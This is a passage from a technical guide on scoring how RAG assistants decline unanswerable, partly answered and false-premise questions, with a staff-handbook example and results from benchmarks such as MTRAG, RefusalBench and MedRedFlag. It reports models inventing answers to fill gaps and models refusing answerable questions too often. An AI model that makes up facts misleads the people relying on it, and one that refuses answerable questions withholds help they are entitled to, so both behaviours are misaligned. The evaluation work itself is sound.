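Three of the researchers checked 100 generated requests for each of two collections and found that 92% fitted their category. News articles are less useful for an internal handbook, because newspapers don't report on details such as a company's mileage rate. A team could instead use another company's handbook to generate plausible questions that its own handbook doesn't cover.

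Peng and colleagues calculate a joint score as 0.7 × correctness on answerable questions + 0.3 × the share of acceptable responses to unanswerable requests, and say that each team should choose its own weights. Their tests show why both parts are needed. On one collection, a stricter prompt raised acceptable responses from 53.2% to 84.3% and left correctness almost unchanged, at 88.4%. Another prompt got 83.0% but cut correctness to 74.8%. On a harder collection, someone who tested only the unanswerable requests would have chosen the same change of prompt, because it raised acceptable responses from 61.7% to 88.0%, but it also cut correctness from 49.0% to 16.0%.

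Another approach starts with a question that the documents answer and damages the evidence. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final question, and keeps the originals for comparison. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) uses 176 instructions for altering a question or its passages to introduce ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, or a request for opinion where the passages offer only facts. Each alteration has three strengths. A competent model should still answer at the lowest strength and decline at the other two.

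For the handbook, a medium alteration might delete the sentence that gives the notice period after probation. A low alteration might keep the figure but add a slightly confusing sentence about a different scheme. An assistant that declines in both cases is reacting to difficulty rather than to missing evidence. A test set made only of unanswerable questions would not reveal this.

Muhamed and colleagues kept an altered example only if every model on a panel approved it. They needed the panel because models approved more of their own examples (91.0% for the single-document benchmark) than of other models' (82.1%). An expert then approved 93.1% of a sample from that benchmark and 88.3% of a sample from the multi-document one, so about one label in ten may still be doubtful.

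The tested models did badly. The best refusal accuracy was 73.0% with one document (Claude 4 Sonnet) and 47.4% with several (DeepSeek-R1). A refusal counted as accurate only if the model also gave the right reason, so this measure is stricter than counting abstentions. GPT-4o failed to decline in only 4.3% of the single-document cases that called for it, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered.

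The easiest method is to keep the question unchanged and withhold the evidence. Brehme and Jatowt (2026), in *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD*, generate questions from a company's existing document database, mark which passages bear on each question, and then replace the language model's search results with passages that don't. Two of the three models they tested recognised more than 99% of these questions as unanswerable, and GPT-5 nano recognised about 94%. Brehme and Jatowt counted a correct answer from memory as a failure.

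The gap between 99% here and 47% in *RefusalBench* partly reflects different models and a different way of marking, but the tasks probably differ in difficulty too. Brehme and Jatowt find their passages with a similarity search, so the passages may well be on a related subject, but a model has judged that none of them helps to answer the question. *RefusalBench* can take a passage that answers the question and remove a single fact, which a model may more easily overlook. Withholding evidence is a good first check, and a model that fails it needs attention, but passing it is weak evidence that a model can cope with passages that almost answer the question. The check also bypasses the search, a design Brehme and Jatowt chose because proving that an entire collection lacks an answer would take substantial extra effort.

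### Detecting that a reply declined to answer

Once the questions are labelled, the scorer has to recognise abstentions. The simplest method is to search for phrases, though this has problems. Lim and colleagues publish two lists, one of 52 phrases typical of abstention, such as "no information", "not specified" and "there is no", and one of 35 typical of safety refusals, such as "can't help" and "cannot answer". They used the lists only to sort replies that a judge had already identified as abstentions, and their sorting agreed with human labels 96% of the time.

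The lists would fail as a detector for the handbook assistant. They would miss "I found nothing in the handbook about leave for contractors", which contains none of the 87 phrases, and flag "There is no limit on sick leave", a direct answer that contains one. "I cannot answer that from the handbook" is an honest abstention, but it matches the safety list, which the software checks first. Phrase matching is dependable mainly when the team controls the wording. For example, *MTRAG*'s prompt instructs models to say "I do not have specific information" if the documents contain no answer, so a search for that sentence will catch every reply that follows the instruction.

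A judge model handles varied wording better. The judge in *MTRAG* reads the question and reply and returns "yes", "no" or "partial", depending on whether the reply indicates that the information is insufficient. It is over 97% accurate. Rosenthal and colleagues later replaced the commercial model behind it with an open-weight one, which a team can run on its own computers, and the scores tracked human ratings as well as before or slightly better. They also added a separate judge for requests for clarification, which agreed with people on 96.2% of 80 replies. This judge counts "I can't answer because I don't have your location" only if the reply also asks for the location.

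Kirichenko and colleagues used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to give a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reply abstains. Human annotators labelled 300 replies, half for tuning the judge and half for testing it, and the judge was 88% accurate. Its task is harder than the *MTRAG* judge's because *AbstentionBench* defines abstention broadly, including caveats, corrections of a false premise and answers that present several viewpoints. A team that copied this prompt to detect "I don't know" would therefore also flag replies that do answer the question.

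The prompt also gives the judge the label for whether the model should have abstained, with a warning that the label may be noisy. This is better not copied, because a judge that relies on the label may record an abstention just because one was due, and an invented answer could then be counted as an honest abstention. The detector should be given only the question and the reply, and the software should combine its result with the answerability label afterwards.

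Lim and colleagues built their judge to distinguish a lack of grounds for answering from an unwillingness to help. It returns two independent true-or-false values, one for whether the reply abstains and one for whether it attempts an answer, so "I'm not sure, but probably ten days" can be true on both. "I can't help with that" counts as abstention only if the reply also gives a reason such as missing information or a false premise. The judge agreed with human labels on 89% of 200 replies, a score of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It marked 44% of the replies as abstentions and people marked 46%, so its errors nearly cancelled out in the total, but they would still affect the scores of individual replies.

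### How often models abstain when they should

*AbstentionBench*, the broadest survey of this behaviour, brings together 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in six groups: questions with no known answer, false premises, facts that may have changed since training, matters of opinion, missing background, and unclear intent. Its main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that model size made almost no difference.

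Training models to reason at length made abstention worse. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, even on mathematics and science, where their accuracy had improved. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy further but left abstention the same or lower. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both the reasoning models and the ordinary ones.

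These models date from 2025 or earlier, and some later results are better. No model handled unanswerable questions well in the original *MTRAG* tests, but Rosenthal and colleagues found DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models comparatively robust, because they frequently gave "I don't know" responses. Brehme and Jatowt also report high detection rates, though their task was probably easier. In *MTRAG-UN*, most models still handled unclear questions poorly, picking a plausible reading and answering it. A team that changes its language model should rerun its unanswerable questions, since the new model may be worse at declining them even if it answers other questions better.

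### The *MTRAG* rule

*MTRAG* combines the answerability label and the detector's verdict as follows.

| | The reply gives a full or partial answer | The reply declines |
|---|---|---|
| **The documents answer the question, at least in part** | Keep the ordinary score | 0 |
| **The documents do not answer it** | 0 | 1 |

The ordinary score matters in only one of the four cells. In the other three, the judge's score for "I don't know" has no effect, whether its prompt calls for a zero or has no rule for that answer.

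The rule greatly changed the benchmark's faithfulness scores on 55 unanswerable questions. Before the rule, human-written reference replies scored 0.18 out of 1, slightly below GPT-4o at 0.19 and Llama 3.1 405B at 0.21. With the rule, the human replies scored 0.87 and both models scored 0.20. Every reply to an unanswerable question now gets either 0 or 1, so these averages mean that the detector found about 48 abstentions among the 55 human replies and 11 among each model's. Before the rule, a different judge, which compared each reply with the human one, had given the models 0.66 and 0.69. Those scores were far too high, because the models mostly answered questions they should have declined.

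*MTRAG* applied the rule to faithfulness and to two scores based on reference answers. It also tried the Ragas relevance score but did not adopt it, partly because many questions in a conversation make no sense without the earlier turns. That score's correlation with human preferences was −0.03. Using the rule with a relevance score therefore goes beyond what *MTRAG* tested. The same logic applies, because the rule overrides the ordinary score wherever a non-answer is involved, but the rule can't improve a relevance score that ranks real answers poorly.

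The rule is also too simple for some purposes. Questions the sources only partly answer need finer treatment, a question with a false premise calls for a correction instead of "I don't know", and a team may want to score declining to answer between 0 and 1. Later sections cover all three.

### The three handbook assistants under the rule

The scorer again gives 0.90 to any on-topic answer, and the table includes the fourth assistant as D. The last column shows what *MTRAG* calls answerability accuracy, the share of questions on which the assistant was right to answer or decline.

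| System | Score with every non-answer at 0 | Score under the *MTRAG* rule | Right to answer or decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which never declines | 0.90 | 0.72 | 80% |
| B, which declines only the 20 unanswerable questions | 0.72 | 0.92 | 100% |
| C, which also declines 40 answerable ones | 0.36 | 0.56 | 60% |
| D, which declines 20 answerable questions and none of the unanswerable ones | 0.72 | 0.54 | 60% |

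A still scores 0.90 on each of the 80 answerable questions but 0 for its 20 invented answers, for an average of 0.72. B scores the same on the 80 and 1 for each of its 20 abstentions, for an average of 0.92. C scores 0.90 on 40 questions, 0 on the 40 it declined needlessly and 1 on the other 20, for an average of 0.56. B's false penalty rate drops from 100% to zero. B also now scores 0.38 higher than D, although the two had identical relevance scores and refusal rates before.

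The rule also keeps lenient scoring from hiding excessive caution, which is the main objection to it. C still scores well below A, and an assistant that declined everything would score only 0.20. That assistant would score higher on a test set with more unanswerable questions, so results are not comparable between sets with different shares of them. *MTRAG* reports a real case of excessive caution. The two smaller Llama models beat the larger one on unanswerable questions because they said "I don't know" too often, and their answerability accuracy was 78% and 71%, against 87% for the larger model. For this reason, the last column should be reported beside the score.

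Whether C ranks below A depends on how much the unanswerable questions count. Under the joint score that Peng and colleagues used, A gets 0.61, B gets 0.91 and C gets 0.63. C moves just ahead of A because the unanswerable questions carry 30% of the weight instead of 20%, and because the joint score measures correctness, so A loses credit for its 10 wrong answers to answerable questions, which still score 0.90 each under the *MTRAG* rule. A would lead again if correctness had a weight above about 0.71.

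### Where the rule fails

Suppose a model labels the 100 handbook questions and makes mistakes at the same rates as the best labeller tested by Joren and colleagues. About five answerable questions would be labelled "unanswerable", and one or two unanswerable questions would be labelled "answerable". A would then score about 0.69, B about 0.86 and C about 0.55. The ranking stays the same, but B, the best system, loses the most because every wrong label turns one of its correct decisions into a zero. Small differences between two good systems may therefore come only from labelling mistakes.

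A person can remove much of this noise by checking only the conflicts, where the assistant answered a question labelled unanswerable or declined one labelled answerable. For B that would be about seven questions in 100. The check misses mistakes that the labeller and the assistant share, such as overlooking the same footnote. Using different models to label and answer should make these less likely, and the bias that Muhamed and colleagues found in models judging their own work is another reason to do so. Labels also go out of date. Once somebody adds a page about contractors to the handbook, "I found nothing" becomes the wrong reply, but the rule will keep rewarding it until someone updates the label.

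If the detector searched for phrases and did not recognise "I found nothing in the handbook", the scorer would treat all 20 of B's abstentions as answers to unanswerable questions. B would get zero for each and fall back to 0.72, level with A. Testing the detector on the assistant's most common ways of declining takes only a few minutes.

**Honest abstentions can hide a poor search.** Suppose assistant E has a language model that behaves perfectly but a search that finds the right page for only 40 of the 80 answerable questions. E answers those 40 and reports that it found nothing for the other 60. If the labels refer to the retrieved passages, all 60 abstentions are correct and E scores 0.96, better than B. An assistant whose search never found anything would score a perfect 1.00. If the labels refer to the whole handbook, E scores 0.56, the same as C, and a developer might waste weeks making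 the language model less cautious when the fault is in the search.

Neither set of labels is enough alone, but together they locate the fault.

| Does the handbook have the answer? | Do the retrieved passages have it? | What "I found nothing" means |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The language model overlooked or distrusted the evidence |
| Yes | No | The search failed, and the reply was honest |
| No | No | The abstention was correct |

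The score based on the whole handbook is the right one to report for the system's quality, because a missing page affects the employee the same way whichever component lost it. The score based on retrieved passages is a fairer measure of the language model and is better for comparing two models that use the same search.

New questions from live users arrive without labels. A model can label them against the retrieved passages, since the sufficient-context test doesn't require a correct answer. Joren and colleagues used FLAMe this way to help decide when a system should abstain. But these labels have the blind spot just described, so every abstention that follows a failed search will be counted as justified. To estimate how many live abstentions are needless, someone has to take a random sample of them and look for the answers in the full document collection. A sample of abstentions contains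 no invented answers, so the same person should also check some of the replies that did answer, starting with those whose passages the model labelled insufficient.

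## Scoring questions the sources answer only in part

Suppose an employee asks the handbook assistant, "What is the mileage rate, when are claims due, and does the rate cover electric cars?" The handbook gives a rate of 40p a mile and says that claims are normally due by the end of the month, but it doesn't mention electric cars. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, the handbook is insufficient for this question, so a scorer built on their labels would reward the assistant for declining, even though that would withhold two facts the employee needs. The *MTRAG* rule would penalise only a complete abstention here. Every other reply would keep its ordinary score, and those scores may favour the wrong reply.

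The assistant could reply in at least four ways.

| Kind of reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| Honest partial answer | The rate is 40p a mile, and claims are normally due by the end of the month. I found nothing about electric cars. |
| Gap-filling answer | The rate is 40p a mile, claims are normally due by the end of the month, and electric cars get the same rate. |
| Silent partial answer | The rate is 40p a mile, and claims are normally due by the end of the month. |
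| Full abstention | I couldn't find that in the handbook. |

Langfuse's judge fails an answer that addresses only some parts of a question, so it would pass the gap-filling answer and fail the other three. The rule makes sense if the handbook covers electric cars and the assistant overlooked the page, but if the handbook doesn't cover them, the assistant can pass only by making something up. A graded score has the same problem in a milder form. If it awards a third of a point for each part the answer addresses, the honest partial answer gets 0.67 and the gap-filling answer gets 1.

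Partial evidence also seems to make models abstain less often. *CLADE* (2026) gave small models pages that named the answer's broader category but not the answer. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83.8% of questions when the page named neither, and on only 55.3% when it named the category. Two other models changed by similar amounts. Many of the extra answers were wrong. However, the models chose from a list of options, which makes guessing easy. In a smaller check without options, no model named the exact answer, and they gave the category instead in 17.5% to 45% of cases.

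### A verdict for each part

Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, scored each part of a question separately. The study uses five three-part questions about UK immigration, international education and software tools. One asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score the student needs, and whether a 70% average is enough. Each question comes with six versions of the reference material. Three versions cover one part of the question, two cover two parts, and one covers all three. The resulting 30 cases contain 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones.

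Mohammadi tried to leave gaps that a model would be likely to fill by guessing. In one case, the material says that the user must pay the health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement to NHS care, but it doesn't say what the payment buys. A model can easily answer that care is free for the whole family, which the material doesn't support.

A judge model then gave every part one of six verdicts. Five of them combine what the material covers with what the reply does.

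| | The material covers this part | The material does not cover it |
|---|---|---|
| **The reply makes a claim** | Correct answer, or correct answer with an unsupported claim added | Unsupported claim |
| **The reply makes no claim** | Unnecessary withholding | Correct withholding |

Refusals on safety or policy grounds get their own verdict, the sixth, because otherwise a model that refuses a lot would look careful. An added claim counts against the reply even if it is true or hedged, as in "I don't know, but it usually depends on X."

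Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered each case five times under each of two prompts. The default prompt contained only the material and a statement that the model was an advisory assistant. The other added a short instruction to answer only from the material and to say which parts of the question the material didn't cover.

| Measure | Claude, default | Claude, instructed | Llama, default | Llama, instructed |
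|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims, as a share of uncovered parts | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Added claims, as a share of covered parts | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Unnecessary withholding, as a share of covered parts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Parts handled correctly | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.87 |

So the default rates mostly reflect how these models behave without instructions on using the material. The instruction had a small drawback for Llama, which began to withhold 7% of the parts it could have answered.

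A relevance score that fails partial answers would reverse this result. The material has a gap in 25 of the 30 cases, and with the instruction Claude left every gap unfilled, so at most one in six of its replies could pass. Claude would score far higher with the default prompt, where it filled most of the gaps, so a developer who tuned the prompt to raise that score would delete the instruction.

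*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found that telling small models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when a passage contained a plausible wrong answer instead of the right one.

### Answers that strengthen the source

Most of the faults that remained under the instruction were cases of strengthening, where a reply states something more firmly than the material does. "Many job sites prohibit bots" became an unqualified "no", and "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". The handbook assistant would make the same mistake if it dropped "normally" and told the employee that claims are due by the end of the month. An employee who had missed that date might then not claim.

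People and judge models can easily tell whether part of a question has been answered, but they often disagree about whether the answer claims slightly more than the sources support. Before Mohammadi's rubric had a verdict for added claims, the judge agreed with Mohammadi's labels on 28 of 30 parts. With that verdict, they agreed on 18 of 30, and five of the twelve disagreements were Mohammadi's mistakes. Clearer rules raised agreement to 20 of 30, or 22 with a stronger judge model, Claude Sonnet 5.5.

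The scores therefore depend heavily on the choice of judge. The figures in the table come from Claude Haiku 4.5, which judged both its own replies and Llama's. When Sonnet scored the same replies, the rate of added claims under the instruction rose from 0.02 to 0.17 for Claude and from 0.08 to 0.19 for Llama. Claude's lead under the default prompt also disappeared. The share of parts handled correctly was 0.54 for Claude and 0.44 for Llama with Haiku as judge, but 0.30 and 0.32 with Sonnet.

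The evidence for the instruction's effect is much stronger. With Sonnet as the judge, the rate of unsupported claims still fell from 0.85 to 0.02 for Claude and from 0.93 to 0.09 for Llama. But this is a pilot study, and one person wrote the cases and the rubric and did all the hand labelling. Both judges come from the same model family. Both tested models are small, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how a stronger model would behave.

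### Why adding a faithfulness score may not help

A faithfulness score should catch the invented rule about electric cars. Mohammadi tested whether the Ragas version could identify which of 20 hand-labelled replies contained at least one unsupported claim. It matched the labels on 15, while Mohammadi's judge matched them on 19.

The figure of 15 overstates how well Ragas did, because it gave all 20 replies less than full marks, including the five that Mohammadi considered clean. A program that flagged every reply without reading it would have done equally well. Changing the threshold didn't help. Ragas counted anything the material didn't state as unsupported, including advice, arithmetic on the supplied figures, and "I don't have that information". The TruLens groundedness prompt gives admissions of missing information full marks, so a team can't assume that two scores with similar names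 will treat an honest partial answer alike.

If Ragas faithfulness counts "I found nothing about electric cars" as unsupported, the four replies to the mileage question score as follows.

| Reply | Relevance, if partial answers fail | Ragas faithfulness | Parts handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest partial answer | Fail | 0.67 | 3 of 3 |
| Gap-filling answer | Pass | 0.67 | 2 of 3 |
| Silent partial answer | Fail | 1.00 | 2 of 3 |
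| Full abstention | Fail | 0.00 | 1 of 3 |

The honest partial answer and the gap-filling answer each contain two supported statements, but the honest one then admits that information is missing, while the other makes it up. Two of the three statements are supported in each answer, so they get the same faithfulness score, and a team that used both measures would still choose the gap-filling answer. Scoring each part of the question separately ranks the honest answer first, because it answers the two covered parts from the handbook and says that the third is missing.

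The last column differs from Mohammadi's rubric in how it treats silence about parts of a question that the sources don't cover. Mohammadi accepts this silence as correct withholding, which would give the silent partial answer 3 of 3. That suits a study of unsupported claims, but an employee who gets the silent reply may not notice that the assistant skipped electric cars, or may assume that the general rate applies. A team that cares about this needs a seventh verdict for gaps that the reply doesn't mention.

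The total out of three can also mislead. The gap-filling and silent replies both get 2, although an invented rule about expenses usually does more harm than a missing one. The number of unsupported claims should therefore appear beside the total.

### Splitting a question into parts

To score this way, somebody has to list the parts of each test question and label each part as covered or not. This is simple when the user has asked three things in one sentence, but harder when the question is broad. In *Do RAG Systems Cover What Matters?*, Xie, Laban and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 break 200 broad questions into about 20 sub-questions each and sort these into core, background and follow-up. On a separate set of questions, people tended to prefer answers that covered the core sub-questions, but covering follow-up ones made an answer less likely to be preferred. A scorer that expected a reply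 to every generated sub-question would therefore reward padding. It is safer to score only what the user asked, plus any core sub-questions that a person has approved.

Xie and colleagues also checked whether three commercial answer engines had a source for each sub-question they answered. Their coverage rate counts an answer whether or not it has a source. Between 7% and 9% of core sub-questions were answered without a cited page that covered them. That is roughly a fifth of the core sub-questions You.com answered and a seventh of those Bing Chat answered. Some of these answers may have come from pages that the engines read but didn't cite, since Xie and colleagues collected only the cited pages. Even so, a coverage rate needs to be paired with a check that the answers are supported. When Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, rewarded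 a customer-support model for coverage alone, a judge flagged 76.7% of its text answers for hallucination, compared with 24.8% when they rewarded only factual precision.

### Clean refusals, hedges and answers

Some replies admit that the requested information is missing, then give related information instead. *MARO* calls these mixed replies hedges, which is not the usual sense of the word. One of its questions asks for the 2024 budget of an on-demand bus service in the Korean city of Cheongju. The reply said that the material did not state the figure, then described the city's general bus subsidies in 2019 and 2020.

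*MARO* tests a question-answering system of the same name, in which several model stages plan the search, draft an answer and check it. The test has 100 questions about Korean regional policy reports, and the reports don't answer 10 of them. The comparison includes a basic RAG system, which searches once and writes one answer, and versions of the full system with a guard that replaces poorly supported answers with a fixed refusal.

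A keyword rule sorts the replies into clean refusals, hedges and answers. A reply counts as a clean refusal if it contains the Korean phrase for "cannot be confirmed" and is shorter than 400 characters. It counts as a hedge if it contains that phrase and is 400 characters or longer, or if it contains one of seven other phrases that admit a gap. All other replies count as answers. The ranges below cover three runs.

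| System | Unanswerable: clean refusals (of 10) | Unanswerable: hedges | Unanswerable: answers | Answerable: clean refusals (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0 | 7–9 | 1–3 | 0 |
| Full system with extra linked passages | 0 | 7–8 | 2–3 | 0 |
| Full system with guard | 5–7 | 3–5 | 0 | 7–11 |
| Full system with guard and extra linked passages | 8 | 2 | 0 | 6–8 |
| Basic RAG | 10 | 0 | 0 | 18–19 |

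The full system's score on a yes-or-no measure of abstention depends heavily on how hedges are counted. It abstained correctly on 7 to 9 of the 10 unanswerable questions if a hedge counts as an abstention, and on none of them if a hedge counts as an answer. Basic RAG scores 10 out of 10 either way, but a test limited to those questions would not show that it also refused a fifth of the answerable ones.

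The ranking on correctness, which a judge scored from 0 to 2, also depends on which questions are included. On the 90 answerable questions, the full system led basic RAG by 0.14. Over all 100, its lead shrank to 0.06 because basic RAG earned full marks for its clean refusals, and that lead was too small to distinguish from chance. Two simplified versions of the full system went from about 0.10 ahead of basic RAG to slightly behind, although neither difference was statistically clear.

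The judge was also lenient towards hedges. The full system scored as well as basic RAG on six of the ten unanswerable questions, although it never refused cleanly. If all its replies to those ten questions had scored 0, it would have finished about 0.07 behind basic RAG in correctness. It also trailed slightly when both systems used a different language model, so its lead in correctness was not secure. Its answers were more complete in every comparison, but *MARO* measures completeness only on answerable questions, where hedges were rare.

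Some of basic RAG's needless refusals may have been missed chances to give a partial answer. Its prompt told it to reply with one fixed sentence if the retrieved passages did not contain the answer, but not what to do if they contained part of it. In 8 or 9 of the needless refusals per run, the search had found at least one of the passages marked as evidence, but it had found all of them in only one. In the other 7 or 8, the model may have had part of the answer. Mohammadi's instruction to say so when part of the answer is missing might help, though *MARO* did not test anything similar.

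Ten unanswerable questions are too few to estimate rates precisely, and nobody checked by hand how the rule separates hedges from answers. For clean refusals, the rule matched human reviewers in 67 of 80 ratings, while the judge's own yes-or-no verdict on refusal matched them in only 45.

An English version of the keyword rule would do badly on the mileage question. It would code the honest partial answer as a hedge, because the reply admits a gap and supplies facts, and it would code the gap-filling reply as a plain answer. The honest reply supplies facts the employee had asked for, unlike the bus reply, since nobody had asked about bus subsidies in 2019. Coding each part separately solves the problem, because the honest reply becomes two answers and one clean refusal.

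The bus reply shows a gap in Mohammadi's verdicts. Its figures probably came from the reports, so a judge looking for unsupported claims could accept them even though they don't answer the question. A part-by-part rubric therefore also needs a verdict for substitutes. *MARO* argues that a figure for the wrong year can mislead a policy researcher as badly as a confident wrong answer, but it has no evidence from readers, and some might welcome an older figure with a clear date. A team can count substitutes separately and read a sample before deciding whether its own users would be misled.

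## Scoring answers that correct a false premise

Some questions have no true answer in the form the user expects. Suppose an employee asks "When do we get the gym allowance?" and the handbook records that the company abolished it in 2024. The assistant should tell the employee that the allowance no longer exists. Any date would be wrong, and "I don't know" would be a poor reply. But a relevance score may penalise the correction because it departs from the question.

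### Direct and corrective answers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* sets out definitions from the logic of questions that Belnap and Steel published in 1976. A direct answer is one that "completely, but just completely, answers the question", and it can be false. "In April" and "in June" are both direct answers to the gym question. A question presupposes a statement if that statement must be true for the question to have a true direct answer. The gym question presupposes that there is a gym allowance, so if there isn't one, every direct answer is false. A reply that denies the presupposition is a corrective answer, which most theorists do not count as a direct answer.

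Some theory therefore supports a judge that fails a correction for not answering the question. But when a question has a false premise, only a false reply can pass by that standard.

Kaplan's *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978) describes a person asking a database which departments that sell knives also sell blade sharpeners. If no department sells knives, "None" is a true direct answer, but it leaves the person believing that some departments do. Kaplan argued that the cooperative reply is "No departments sell knives", and used the word "stonewalling" for replies that are accurate but ignore what the person is trying to find out.

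The handbook assistant could stonewall too. If no staff get a gym allowance and an employee asks "Do part-time staff get a gym allowance?", the reply "No" is true and direct, but the employee may conclude that full-time staff get one. The reply would probably score well on both relevance and groundedness, so a test set needs a few questions like this, each paired with the expected correction.

Kaplan's program, CO-OP, checked for false premises. When a query returned nothing, the program tested each part of it separately. If a user asked which students got Fs in linguistics courses and the database contained no linguistics courses, the program replied "I don't know of any linguistics courses." This wording claims no more than the database can support. Similarly, a handbook assistant can say "There is no gym allowance" if the handbook records that the allowance ended, but if the handbook never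 mentions one, it should say only "I found no gym allowance in the handbook."

### How scorers may penalise a correction

The failures described here are predictions based on how the scorers work. None of the studies discussed below ran an ordinary relevance scorer on corrections.

Ragas generates questions from the answer and compares them with the original question. From "The gym allowance comes with your April pay", a model would easily generate "When does the gym allowance come?", which is almost what the employee asked. From "The gym allowance ended in 2024", it might generate "When did the gym allowance end?" The two generated questions share most of their words, so the correction may score only slightly lower. If the correction also describes a benefit that replaced the allowance, the generated questions may be about that benefit instead, and the score could fall even though the reply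 is more useful.

A firm correction shouldn't trigger the noncommittal flag, because it isn't evasive, vague or ambiguous. A careful one, such as "I don't know of any gym allowance", is more likely to trigger it because it resembles the prompt's examples of noncommittal answers.

A judge with a written rubric may also give a correction a low score because it answers a related question instead of the one asked. Langfuse lists this among the failures a relevance judge should catch, and "It ended in 2024" fits that description. Telling the judge to accept corrections would not solve the problem, because a judge that can't see the documents would also accept a reply that disputes a true premise.

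The *MTRAG* rule could also score corrections wrongly. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, a page recording the end of the allowance is insufficient for the gym question, because it supports no plausible date. A labeller would therefore mark the question unanswerable. The detector looks for replies that say there is insufficient information, and a firm correction doesn't say that. The rule would probably treat the correction as an answer to an unanswerable question and give it 0, while "I couldn't find that in the handbook" would get 1. Questions with false premises therefore need their own label and scoring rule.

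### How often models correct false premises

Three datasets from 2023 are the usual starting point. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) describes (QA)² as a collection of real search queries, such as "Where was the Titanic built Southampton". The Titanic was built in Belfast. CREPE takes its questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter of them have a false premise. FalseQA contains questions with false premises and questions with true ones, and its creators trained models on both.

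Labels for false premises can go out of date too. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* removed a FalseQA question from its benchmark that asked when a television character died. The character was alive when the question was labelled, but a later episode could change that.

According to *MultiHoax* (2025), recent models easily handle false-premise questions that earlier ones struggled with, so tests need subtler premises. Models do much worse on subtler questions. For *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote patient questions based on common myths about cancer. In one, a family has heard from friends that a 70-year-old woman's lymphoma is too advanced to treat, and asks what to expect. A model may describe palliative care without mentioning that doctors can treat advanced lymphoma and sometimes cure it.

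The best model in the original test, Gemini 1.5 Pro, fully corrected 27.2% of the false premises. In a later version of the study, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet each corrected 43% or less. Readers can infer little from these rates about ordinary questions, because Zhu and colleagues kept only questions that a model had already failed. Physicians then reviewed 888 of them and approved 585. A judge model marked each reply −1, 0 or 1, and only a 1 counted as a correction, partly because partial corrections were hard to distinguish from none.

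The wording of a question also affects whether a model challenges a false claim. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into queries at five levels of insistence. The mildest asks neutrally whether the claim is true, and the strongest demands a written piece with evidence for it. Models using step-by-step reasoning failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims overall, and 37% to 70% at the most insistent level. A neutral reply counted as a failure. The models included GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro and date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

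Even a model that notices a false premise may answer the question anyway. For *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) collected 1,103 real questions from a Reddit medical forum, choosing ones where a clinician had corrected the patient's assumption instead of answering as asked. They tested five models on 100 of the questions and gave each reply two separate verdicts.

| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Still gave what the patient asked for |
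|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72% | 80% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% |

The two percentages add up to 161, so at least 61 of GPT-5's 100 replies must have done both. For example, a 67-year-old woman with diabetes asked how to take a splinter out of her red toe, which needed urgent examination. GPT-5 warned her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, then gave her instructions anyway. A physician reviewed ten GPT-5 replies that contained a correction, and in three of them the correction took up 5% of the text or less.

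Telling the models which assumptions were false raised GPT-5's correction rate to 100% and Claude's to 99%. But GPT-5 still gave patients what they asked for in 60% of cases, and Claude did so in 33%. A scorer that checks only for a correction would miss this failure.

### What search does to these questions

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* compared nine models with and without a search tool. Its false-premise set has 192 questions that a model should not answer as asked, and 192 similar ones with true premises. With search, accuracy on the true-premise questions rose from 50.8% to 65.3% on average. On the false-premise questions, the share of replies in which the models abstained or corrected the premise fell from 69.6% to 60.7%.

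One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounted for more than half of that fall, dropping from 83.4% to 33.7%. The other eight lost 3.8 points on average, and two of them improved slightly. The evidence that search makes models accept false premises is therefore weaker than the average suggests. The study's headline 12.8% drop in abstention, across all its kinds of unanswerable question, is also a relative figure, equal to a fall of 7 percentage points from 54.7% to 47.7%.

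In one case, search made the answer worse. When asked to list two dragons that a cotton rat can eat, GPT-4o-mini replied without search that dragons are mythical. After one search, it named two lizards, the Australian and Chinese water dragons, and explained that they eat small mammals. It had found real animals called dragons but reversed which animal was supposed to eat the other.

Documents seldom mention what does not exist, and across all the unanswerable questions, only 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents contained any sign that the question had no answer. Six models abstained about 89% to 99% of the time when all the evidence suggested there was no answer, but only 16% to 20% of the time when it all suggested there was one. These are correlations, and the questions in each group may differ in other ways. Adding ten artificial documents about missing information for each question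 raised abstention by only 3.6 points, possibly because the search ranked them poorly. Still, it takes little effort to leave a line in the handbook recording that the gym allowance ended, instead of deleting the page.

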